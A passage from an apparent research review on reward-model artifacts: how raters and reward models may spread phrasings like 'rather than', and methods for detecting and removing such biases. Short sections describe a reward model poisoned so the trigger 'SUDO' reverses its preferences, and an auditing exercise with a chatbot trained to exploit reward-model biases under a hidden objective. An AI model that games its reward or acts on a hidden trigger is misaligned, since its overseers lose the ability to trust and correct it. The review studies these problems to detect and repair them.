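A preference of this size would also need a lot of amplification to explain the rise of "underscore", which became 29 times as common. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 52.4% of the time corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.1. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, training at k = 10 would multiply the odds of such text by about 2.6, and a 29-fold increase would take a k of about 35. Repeated rounds of training could supply the extra amplification, or the real raters could have had stronger preferences than these participants. Human feedback could also be only one of several causes.

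### "Rather than", from raters to readers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) follows a single phrase through more of these steps. It compares 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, while "instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer, so a general increase in contrasts doesn't explain the change.

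The researchers then had chatbots write papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real papers. GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase no more often than papers from 2019 did. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, used it in every paper, at 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words in their first drafts. Three recent Claude models, given 100 of the same titles and abstracts, used it in nearly every paper, though at lower rates.

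Zamaraeva and colleagues analyzed four public preference datasets to see whether raters reward the phrase. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 means a response with the phrase is more likely to win.

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | "Rather than" | "Instead of" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
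| HelpSteer2 | People | 7,000 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 22,000 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

The human raters favored "rather than" more than the model raters did. With an odds ratio of 1.37, a response with the phrase beats an otherwise equal one without it 58% of the time. Even the odds ratio of 1.24 in HelpSteer3 could have a large effect after training, making a rare phrase about seven times as common at k = 9. But the analysis controls only for length. Responses with "rather than" may also weigh more options or explain choices more carefully, and raters may have been rewarding that.

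The test on reward models comes closer to isolating the effect of the phrase. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and scored each in three versions: as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by one of the same length that drew no contrast. They used four Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the three that Fein and colleagues tested.

All four reward models gave higher average scores to the original than to the shortened sentence. The replacement clause earned more than half of that advantage too, so that share came from having more text in that position. This adds to Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward models often scored padded maths solutions too low. The original also beat the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases, by an average of 0.26 to 1.13 points depending on the reward model. In the Bradley-Terry model, the smallest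 and largest of those gaps correspond to win rates of 56% and 76%. Differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain the result.

The replacement clauses weaken this comparison because Claude wrote them afterwards to fill a space, while an author wrote each original clause to fit an argument. The originals may therefore have scored higher because they were more relevant. If relevance were the whole explanation, the 90 sentences from 2019 should show the same advantage, but it was clear with only two of the four reward models. This suggests that something about recent uses is rewarded more. Testing several replacements for each sentence would help show whether the contrast or the content earns the extra reward.

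Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that "rather than" spread because it makes a response seem careful and honest. A model can look well calibrated by mentioning a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". The UltraFeedback dataset allows a partial test, because its developers randomly assigned each response an instruction to be, for example, helpful or honest. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of the more emphatic "not only X but Y" by 32%.

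Random assignment makes this good evidence that asking for honesty changes the phrasing. But the models date from 2023, and an instruction is different from a training objective. Asking for an explicit level of confidence didn't increase the use of "rather than", so the appearance of honesty may affect the phrasing more than calibration does.

The most direct test of training went against the theory that preference training produces the habit. Tülu 3 has a public version from each stage of training, and its preference data slightly favor "rather than". The researchers had each version write papers from the same 100 sources. The phrase did not become more common after preference training or after the reinforcement learning that followed. The papers were short and contained few uses of the phrase, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, preference training doesn't always produce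 the habit. Outsiders can't examine the preference data used by the companies whose chatbots have the habit.

### Epanorthosis

A related mannerism is epanorthosis, in which speakers correct themselves for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted three forms of it in texts by three Claude models and in human writing from seven genres. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. There was no clear difference in the other five genres.

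Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres at once, and the human speeches are at least a century old. Boggia thinks human feedback is probably the decisive cause, but describes this as an inference from the research on "delve". The study did not compare models before and after feedback. If the pattern is real, it also counts against the simple explanation that feedback rewarded the figure wherever it appeared. That should have made the figure more common in informal answers, which are much closer than speeches to what chatbot raters usually read.

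### Pretraining, recycled text and repetition

Each of these habits could have started in the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. For "delve" and the goblins, the evidence is mostly against this. "Delve" was rare in the likely sources, and OpenAI argues that if the goblins were an internet fashion, they would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT's personalities.

The evidence that pretraining contributes is stronger for flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a pattern of activations associated with sycophancy from early versions of a base model and added it to a chat version of Olmo 3. The chat model became noticeably more sycophantic, even when the pattern came from a version that had seen only 210 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens. A model can therefore represent flattery long before any rater is involved, though this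 doesn't show that it flatters people unprompted. Later training may still determine how often it does so, as the different versions of GPT-4o suggest.

Recycled model output explains some word habits better than others. Little chatbot text was in circulation when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, so "delve" is very unlikely to have come from recycling. But the jump in "rather than" between GPT-4o and later models could have come from either a change in preference data or training on answers from other models that already had the habit. Researchers now use the phrase far more in their papers, and future models will learn from those papers too.

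The remaining explanation, that the mannerisms are ordinary and readers have become sensitive to them, may account for part of the reputation of epanorthosis, which Boggia found at roughly human rates in most genres. It can't explain the counts of "goblin" or "rather than", because readers' reactions don't affect a program's word counts. The question is hard to settle for the newest chatbots. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements, and users reported both persistent tics and clearer prose.

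Zamaraeva and colleagues have some evidence that recent uses of "rather than" are more irritating than older ones. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying and 11.5% of a larger group from 2026, and the other found 0% and 8.3%. Sensitivity to the phrase alone can't explain the difference, because every sentence contained it. In the recent sentences, the phrase was more often used to disparage the rejected alternative or to deny a claim that nobody had made.

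However, the two annotators rarely objected to the same sentences. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them, 19 annoyed both. One annotator felt more irritated as the work went on, but the labels show no overall rise in annoyance. Papers from 2026 use the phrase about eight times on average, so the researchers estimate that about half of them contain a use that would annoy a given annotator.

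Repetition may also explain how raters can reward a phrase that readers dislike. A single "rather than" may make one response slightly better than another, so a rater who prefers that response has made no mistake. Readers come to dislike the phrase only when they see it in every answer, and comparing two responses doesn't measure that effect. A reward model trained on such choices therefore gives the phrase the same bonus every time.

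Developers could test this by showing some raters one answer from each of two chatbots and other raters twenty answers from each. If the phrase won votes in the first group and lost them in the second, the problem would be asking about one answer at a time, and more careful raters would not fix it.

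## Methods for finding artifacts, and how well they have been tested

Researchers who suspect that a reward model favours a phrase can check by scoring the same response with and without it. Finding an artifact that nobody has named is harder, because any of a response's many features could matter. OpenAI could trace the word "goblin" to a faulty reward only because someone had already noticed it. Several newer methods search for candidate artifacts automatically, and most then test each one by editing responses.

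### Clustering attribution maps

An attribution map covers a single image, and nobody can carefully study thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts all the maps for a category into a few groups.

They make each map by starting from the model's output score and working backward, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with a share of 2 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

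The researchers then shrink the maps to a common size and link similar ones. The eigenvalues of the resulting network indicate how cleanly it splits into groups, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are. Finally, a person looks at each group and works out what its pictures have in common.

For the horse classifier, this method produced four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, presumably because making the maps the same shape puts the tag in a different place in each. The method also exposed the padding around aeroplanes.

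Both artifacts stayed in a fixed place. A watermark that moved around the picture would probably produce a looser group. The method doesn't transfer easily to text, because a phrase can appear anywhere in a chatbot's answer.

### Whether the maps show what a model has learned

A more basic objection is that attribution maps may highlight a watermark whether or not the model uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. They trained 25 networks on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it could not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

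The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures where the watermark followed the same pattern, but fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 in both conditions.

The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. The researchers divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, regardless of the network's training dataset. This held for five attribution methods, including two variants of the one used on the horses. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. The ratio was highest for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

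Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to whatever stands out in a picture. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the watermark. The researchers also reversed the colour code so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well as before, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

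Even a perfectly good model may, in theory, give weight to an uninformative mark. Suppose one reading of a picture is a + w, where a is the evidence about the animal and w is the brightness added by a watermark. A second reading measures w alone. The best estimate of a is the first reading minus the second, so the second reading gets a weight of −1 although it contains no information about the animal. A map that highlights the second reading correctly shows that the model uses it, but misleadingly suggests that the estimate depends on the watermark. Erasing the watermark changes both readings by the same amount, so the estimate stays the same.

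The finding about the horse tag still holds because it rests on erasing the tag and pasting it elsewhere, not on maps. Only one of the two classifiers produced maps that highlighted the tag. A bias toward conspicuous marks would not by itself explain that difference, but the two models were built so differently that their maps may not be comparable.

The aeroplane padding also fits the critique poorly, because it was plain and had no structure for an edge detector to find, though bright areas can attract importance too. The researchers confirmed this finding by editing the pictures, so it doesn't depend on the maps either. Clustering attribution maps can still suggest artifacts to test. If a group of maps all highlight a watermark, that is a reason to erase the watermark and see whether the model's predictions change, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on the watermark.

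### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* automates both steps for text classifiers. On MultiNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, GPT-4o read 5,000 examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for each example, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis, so that a program could check every pattern against every example.

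Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172. The researchers kept patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation. They ranked these by strength, frequency and precision, and took the top ten.

GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, so that the model being tested could be compared on both versions. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. The tested model counted as using the pattern if removing it lowered the probability the model gave the associated label by more than 3 points on average, and by more than chance would explain. A person checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

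BERT used nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a later model of similar design trained on the same data, used six. Three patterns that helped BERT recognise contradictions had no clear effect on RoBERTa, so someone who searched only the data would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on them.

The pattern most strongly associated with a label combined a word like "always" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the test on both models because only 27 usable examples contained it, too few to rule out chance. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The failure is therefore poor evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a model won't necessarily use a strong association in the data, though that conclusion is true in general.

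The researchers also tested the method on film reviews, where it should have confirmed no artifacts. Words like "terrible" and "superb" strongly predict a review's label because they express the opinion that the label records. The statistical stage selected ten such patterns from each of two datasets. Thirteen had enough examples to test by rewriting, and the method confirmed none of them as artifacts. When a rewrite expressed the same opinion in other words, BERT's prediction barely changed. This suggests that the editing stage prevents false alarms, though the researchers ran it with only one trained model per dataset.

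The method did less well at separating artifacts from the task on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The dataset has annotations for eight identity groups, because models often treat any mention of such a group as a sign of toxicity. Without seeing the annotations, the method found patterns covering six of the eight groups, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for the most predictive single words found only insults. But the method's pattern with the largest effect on the models was also a list of insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid", and insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Even when an edit shows that a model uses a feature, a person still has to decide whether the model should use it.

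GPT-4o may also have drawn some of the patterns from its training data, since researchers have written about the artifacts in both datasets for years. Finding published artifacts is weaker evidence that the method works than finding an unpublished one.

### What the search found in RewardBench 2

The researchers also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They didn't test a reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's answers, not what any model has learned from them.

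| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal when the prompt involves personal information | Correct answers | 161 |
| Safety | Words of apology | Correct answers | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Wrong answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Wrong answers | 6.1 |
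| Factuality | Section headings | Correct answers | 2.8 |

The search found no significant pattern in the part on following precise instructions, where it tried 95.

Some of these patterns are not artifacts. Safety questions often test whether a model refuses to reveal personal information. In the part where several answers are equally correct, responses naming a Harry Potter house were more often marked correct. The researchers call this noise from a particular topic, but a question asking for one of the houses would produce the same pattern because the names would be correct answers.

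The opening phrase in the mathematics answers is more suspicious. Offering to help doesn't make an answer more correct, so the phrase may be a habit of one chatbot that happened to solve more of the problems. A reward model that learned to recognise that chatbot's style could do well on these questions without checking the mathematics. Likewise, a reward model that favoured apologies could do well on the safety questions. Removing the phrases and scoring the answers again would show how much of a reward model's result depends on them.

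### Explanations of a reward model's choices

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reward model instead of the dataset. A language model, the explainer, is given two responses and told which one the reward model scored higher. It then writes several short descriptions of behaviour that might explain the difference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

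Another language model then makes two edits to test each description. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that response's score. Training with DPO makes the explainer more likely to produce descriptions that pass both tests. The trained explainer can then describe new pairs without these edits, although its descriptions still need checking.

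The researchers tested this on three reward models with three explainers, using 300 new pairs and three descriptions per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. For an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes, the rate was 19% to 23%. Training helped, but more than half of the trained explainers' descriptions still failed at least one test.

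Both tests are also easier to pass than they sound, because the behaviour is always added to the worse-scoring response and removed from the better-scoring one. Rewriting will often improve a response that scored badly and spoil one that scored well, whatever the edit was meant to do. Applying descriptions written for unrelated pairs would show how often this happens.

In one published example, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the better response is described as inviting the user to say which kind of wave they mean. An edit replaced the weaker response's closing question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with one about which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. Adding the new question may have raised the score, or removing the old one may have, or both. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3, which still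 counted as a pass.

To look for general biases, He and colleagues collected descriptions from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, kept those that passed, and had a language model group the ones that seemed unrelated to quality. They ended with six candidates:

- padding;
- formal or prestigious wording;
- repeating the user's own details;
- adding neighbouring topics;
- sounding decisive;
- giving a precise level of uncertainty.

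The last is the least familiar. In the researchers' example, the phrase "with roughly 80–90% confidence" is added to a plain forecast of 70% accuracy, although nothing in the prompt supports those numbers. A reward model that favours such phrases would train a chatbot to invent them. Ranges are useful when evidence supports them, so the artifact would be a preference for ranges regardless of the evidence. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest such a bias but too few to measure how common it is.

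### A search for a judge's biases

Developers often use a chatbot as a judge of responses, and *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for the biases of such judges. It starts with seven known biases and a collection of preference pairs. A larger teacher model rewrites the rejected response in each pair to appeal to one of those biases. The judge then chooses between the two responses and explains its choice.

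To find biases, the researchers ask the judge to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning, and the teacher names any bias it finds there. After merging duplicates, the teacher rewrites the rejected responses in a separate test set to appeal to each new candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten responses than on the originals, the candidate is added to the list and the cycle starts again, for up to four rounds.

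This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. They included a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, the accepted biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points.

Any rise in errors, however small, counts as confirmation of a bias. A harmless rewrite will change some of a judge's choices, and the error rate will go up about half the time. This matters most for judges that are already close to guessing. The smallest judge had an original error rate of 48.6% and the longest list of biases, with 48. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models have fewer biases to find, but weaker judges may just produce more confirmations by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole average rise in errors, though it could account for many individual biases on the lists.

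The length of the list also depends on the teacher. For the same 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, one teacher found 29 biases, another 19 and a third 9, so the length of the list can't be a count of the judge's biases.

Much of the rise in errors may come from response length, an artifact that was already well known. The rewritten responses were longer, so the researchers cut them to roughly the length of the originals and retested two of the judges on another benchmark.

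| Judge | Errors on original pairs | After rewriting | After rewriting and cutting to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

About nine-tenths of the original rise has gone, though Lai and colleagues cite the remainder as evidence that length is not the main cause. Cutting a response short can also remove the biased material or make the response look unfinished, so this comparison may understate the effect of the new biases. As a control, the researchers also cut responses that the teacher had only lengthened. The judges' error rates were 3.3 and 6.2 points lower on those than on the other cut responses. That difference is perhaps a fairer estimate of what the new biases add, but it is much smaller than the roughly 20 points that the rewriting seemed to produce.

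The method found weaknesses that other judges share. The researchers used ten biases found in the smallest judge to rewrite a benchmark, and kept 1,178 pairs after human checks. Four of five stronger models did no better than guessing on these pairs, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. But the researchers had kept only pairs that another capable model got wrong twice. Some of those pairs would have been hard without any added bias, so the error rates don't measure how much the biases contributed.

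### Sparse autoencoders inside a reward model

The methods for text described so far examine only the text a model takes in and the score or choice it gives out. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to examine what happens in between. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains one on activations from a middle layer of each of four reward models. For every pair of responses, the researchers average each feature over the words of each response and take the difference between the two averages. A small classifier then learns from these differences to recognise pairs in which a harmless change has reversed the reward model's preference.

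They used three kinds of change. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score until the preference reversed. In another, they added "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response and a warning to the better one. The third used a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data, so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reversed its preferences.

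On pairs from HH-RLHF, the classifier detected these changes with 92% to 98% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, but only 51% to 79% using the raw activations. The difference was greatest for paraphrases, where the raw activations were almost useless. For the corrupted model, accuracy rose from 54% to 93%.

These figures are impressive for checking a known artifact, but they don't show that the method can find an unknown one. The researchers chose each change, made examples of it and trained a separate classifier to recognise it. Someone who already knew about "SUDO" could find it with an ordinary text search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that the method keeps its advantage over raw activations on variants the classifier had not seen, but those were still variants of changes the researchers had chosen.

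An accurate detector can also produce many false alarms when an artifact is rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 94% of altered pairs and 94% of ordinary ones, and one pair in a hundred is altered. Among 10,000 pairs, it would flag 94 altered pairs and 594 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

To find an unnamed artifact, a researcher would have to work in the opposite direction, first looking for features that move the score, then reading the responses in which they are active, naming each feature, and editing responses to test it. Movva et al. did the reading and naming for preference data, without looking inside a reward model. He et al. cite two other projects that use sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in reward models. Such a search could reveal biases that neither a language model nor a person would propose. But someone still has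 to recognise what each feature represents, and it is easy to give a vague feature a confident name.

### Blind tests

The best way to test a search method is to plant an artifact in a model and give the model to people who don't know what the artifact is. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. One group trained a chatbot on invented documents describing biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The group then trained the chatbot to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. Four other teams knew that something was wrong with the chatbot and had to find out what.

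Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it did not find the objective. Access may explain the difference, but because only one team lacked it, skill or luck could also be the reason.

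The exercise tested whether people could find a planted objective, which is closer to the real problem than detecting a phrase the researchers chose themselves. But it was easier than the real problem because the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words, and teams could find them by searching. An ordinary preference dataset has no document stating that raters like long answers. The teams also knew there was something to find, so the exercise didn't measure how often they would wrongly conclude that a model had a hidden objective.

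### Access, cost and false alarms

We can't rank the methods by their published results, because each counts something different as a hit. *UNMASK* counts patterns that change a classifier's output, He and colleagues count explanations of individual pairs, and Lai and colleagues count named biases. The methods' requirements and likely failures are easier to compare.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Likely false alarms |
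|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering attribution maps | The model's internals and a set of pictures | A person's time to interpret each group | Conspicuous marks that the model ignores |
| *UNMASK* | Labelled examples and the model's probabilities | $9.54 in fees for one run on MultiNLI, mostly for rewriting | Features that belong to the task, such as insults |
| He and colleagues | The reward model's scores for new text | Training an explainer and rewriting responses | Edits that improve or spoil a response in other ways |
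| Lai and colleagues | The judge's choices and explanations | Rewriting the whole test set for every candidate | Chance rises in errors, and longer responses |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | The reward model's internals | Training an autoencoder for each reward model | Ordinary pairs, when the artifact is rare |

Outsiders can use only some of these methods on a commercial chatbot. They can ask it to judge responses, so Lai and colleagues' search would work in principle, but the researchers found the full procedure too expensive to run on closed models. Outsiders usually can't access the company's reward model, where an artifact such as the goblin bonus would be easiest to measure.

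The three methods that search text all rely on language models to propose or name candidates, so they share a blind spot. The models are good at suggesting biases that people have written about, such as padding and false confidence. They may be much worse at suggesting something like the difference between two chatbots' phrasing, which has no common name and may consist of hundreds of small habits. *UNMASK* is further limited to patterns that fit in a line of code.

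A fair comparison would use reward models trained on the same preference pairs, each with a different planted artifact, plus one with none. One artifact could be as simple as the blue diamonds in *Selective Tie Learning*, and another could be a chatbot's writing style. Each method would get the same models and the same budget, without being told what to look for. Counting the planted artifacts each method named, and any artifacts it reported in the model without a planted one, would give the first hit and false-alarm rates that are comparable across methods.

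## Attempts to remove artifacts, and what they show about the cause

If removing a supposed cause of a bias also removes the bias, the result supports that explanation, provided the repair changed nothing else that could account for it. Movva and colleagues came close to meeting this condition when they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs involving refusals and retrained the reward model. By contrast, the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added would have weakened a preference for jargon whatever its cause. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and also filtered its training data, so the outcome doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

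Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the correlation between a response's length and its score then fell from 0.72 to −0.13 for the answers to open questions and from 0.55 to −0.09 for the technical forum, as we would expect if the imbalance had caused the preference for longer answers. For the machine-written dialogues, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer answers had won most often in that dataset. Something that accompanies length, perhaps the wording of the deliberately unhelpful responses, probably sustained the preference there.

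Balancing also lowered the reward model's accuracy on the open questions from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This could mean that the model had learned little except length. But when another group repeated the balancing on the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the details of training may matter too.

### Training on ties

As a more selective repair, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data and choosing the winner of each by coin flip. The two responses in a tie differ only in the artifact, such as length. A model that gives both the same score receives a penalty of 0.69 whichever one wins. If it scores the longer response 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13 when that response wins and 2.13 when it loses, an average of 1.13. Training therefore pushes the gap toward zero, and it affects only the artifact's weight because the responses are otherwise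 the same.

In the earlier formula for that weight, ties change a single quantity. The coin flips make the artifact differences average out, so m_z gains nothing, and the equal quality of the responses means that ties add nothing to m_x, V_x or C. But squared differences don't cancel. With t ties for every ordinary pair, and a mean squared artifact difference of A within the ties, the weight becomes

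w_z = (2/β) · (V_x·m_z − C·m_x) / (V_x·(V_z + t·A) − C²)

Suppose the artifact doesn't overlap with quality, V_z is 1, and A is 5. The artifact then keeps 64% of its former weight if ties make up 10% of the training data, and 32% if they make up 30%. Simulations of a linear model closely followed this curve.

Ties don't change the formula's numerator, which limits what we can learn about causes from this repair. They shrink the artifact's weight whether it came from a rater's habit, a noisy reading of quality or a difference between the models that wrote the responses. A successful repair confirms that the weight was harmful, but doesn't show how the model acquired it.

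The small neural network described earlier picked the better response only about 25% of the time after the researchers reversed its shortcut, however much data it had. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%, but the network still relied on the artifacts. In runs with 50,000 pairs, its accuracy was about 70 points higher when the artifacts agreed with quality than when they conflicted, and ties reduced that gap only to about 45 points.

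To test a language model, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO to choose between two described hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in training the better hotel usually also had a newer building, a larger lobby and more staff. To make a tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal quality and gave one the most impressive of these irrelevant details and the other the least impressive. For comparison, they also made weaker ties, in which the slightly better hotel got the more impressive details. Ties made up 30% of the data.

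| Training data | Details accompany quality, as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Weaker ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with strong contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In the last row, the model surprisingly did better when the details were misleading than when they were random. One explanation is that reversed details always favor the worse hotel, in proportion to the difference in quality. If the model gives the details less weight than quality, reversing them narrows the gap between two hotels without changing their order. Random details can differ greatly between two hotels of similar quality, so even a small remaining weight on them can change the choice. If so, the test with random details better measures how much the model still relies on them, and on that test the strong ties were barely better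 than the weak ones.

### Choosing the most useful ties

Making ties takes work, and training on a tie won't change a model that already gives the two responses equal scores. *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, gives two rules for choosing ties from a larger pool. Both rules use a model already trained on the ordinary pairs.

The first rule estimates how much training on each tie would reduce reliance on the artifact. The estimate combines the direction in which the tie pushes the model with how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in that direction. In a linear model, the estimates were off by about 4% and correctly showed that training on some ties would increase reliance. The second rule, which takes much less computation, picks the ties on which the model's scores differ most. Under the paper's assumptions about how ties vary, this is the best rule that uses scores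 alone.

The researchers tested both rules on a version of the hotel task and on the safety task with blue diamonds, choosing from 2,000 ties. With 500 ties chosen by score gap, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On reversed diamond pairs, it was 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. The score-gap rule, which takes less compute, did about as well as the influence estimate on hotels and better on diamonds. Using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on reversed diamond pairs to 75.5%, but lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss on those pairs is expected, because the diamonds did help predict the winner in training.

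The same experiments suggest that accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a repair. The results above come from models trained from scratch on ordinary pairs and ties together. The researchers also continued training the model that had already learned the artifact. With the full pool, its accuracy on hotels with random details rose from about 73% to 86.9%, but its average squared score gap on ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. For the model trained from scratch, the gap fell to 0.48. Continued training may have spread all the scores further apart, so quality outweighed the artifact more often even though the artifact had as much effect as before. Such a model would probably still fail on responses of similar quality.

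### Who decides that two responses are equal

Each of these ties depends on someone knowing that the two responses are equally good. Removing a diamond clearly doesn't change an answer's quality, but adding 100 words might, and whether a flattering answer is as good as a plain one can depend on whether the user is right. Disagreement between raters doesn't establish a tie either, since careless raters can disagree even when one response is much better.

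In simulations by Moya and colleagues, ties with slight differences in quality still reduced artifact weight, as long as the artifact varied much more than quality did. But mislabeled ties could do more harm if ties were chosen by score gap. If some of the ties were false, the largest gaps might belong to pairs in which the model had correctly scored the better response higher, and training would then teach it to ignore the difference in quality.

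RRM, a method from 2024, takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one, because neither answers it. The reward model then learns not to reward length or formatting unless the response is relevant, and nobody has to identify the artifact. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, RRM raised a Gemma 2 chatbot's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 test from 33.5% to 52.5% while making its answers shorter. But the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

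RRM's developers attribute that fall to the type of question. It could also be a side effect of the method, because two responses to unrelated prompts usually differ in substance as well as style. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that such a pair also affects the weights for features that matter, so the theory of ties doesn't cover it. A sound argument and a muddled one are both useless as answers to a different question, but training the model to score them equally could weaken its ability to tell them apart.

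Later methods construct their pairs more deliberately. CROME uses a language model to identify which qualities should matter, then builds pairs around them. It raised the same kind of win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, with slightly more refusals of harmless requests. Kim and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for length and reported a rise from 19.0% to 37.2%, using a much weaker chatbot. The starting models differ too much to tell from these gains which method works better.

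### Editing a reward model's representations

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without changing its training data. They average the model's final internal numbers over long responses and, separately, over short responses to the same prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for length. They then remove the part of each response's numbers that lies along this direction before the model calculates a score.

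In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a team that includes three of the same researchers tested this edit and an alternative, post-hoc calibration, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Each repaired reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and a judge compared its picks with the original model's. The table gives the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt, and the win rate after adjusting for length.

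| Reward model | Correlation before repair | After editing | After calibration | Win rate, editing | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
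| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Editing helped most on the DeBERTa model, which had the strongest preference for length, and it also raised that model's accuracy on maths problems from 32.8% to 36.4%, as we would expect if the length direction mostly represented an unwanted bias. In the Allen Institute model, the edit almost eliminated the correlation with length but made the chosen answers worse. That model's length direction must also have contained something useful, so the bias measure alone would have been misleading.

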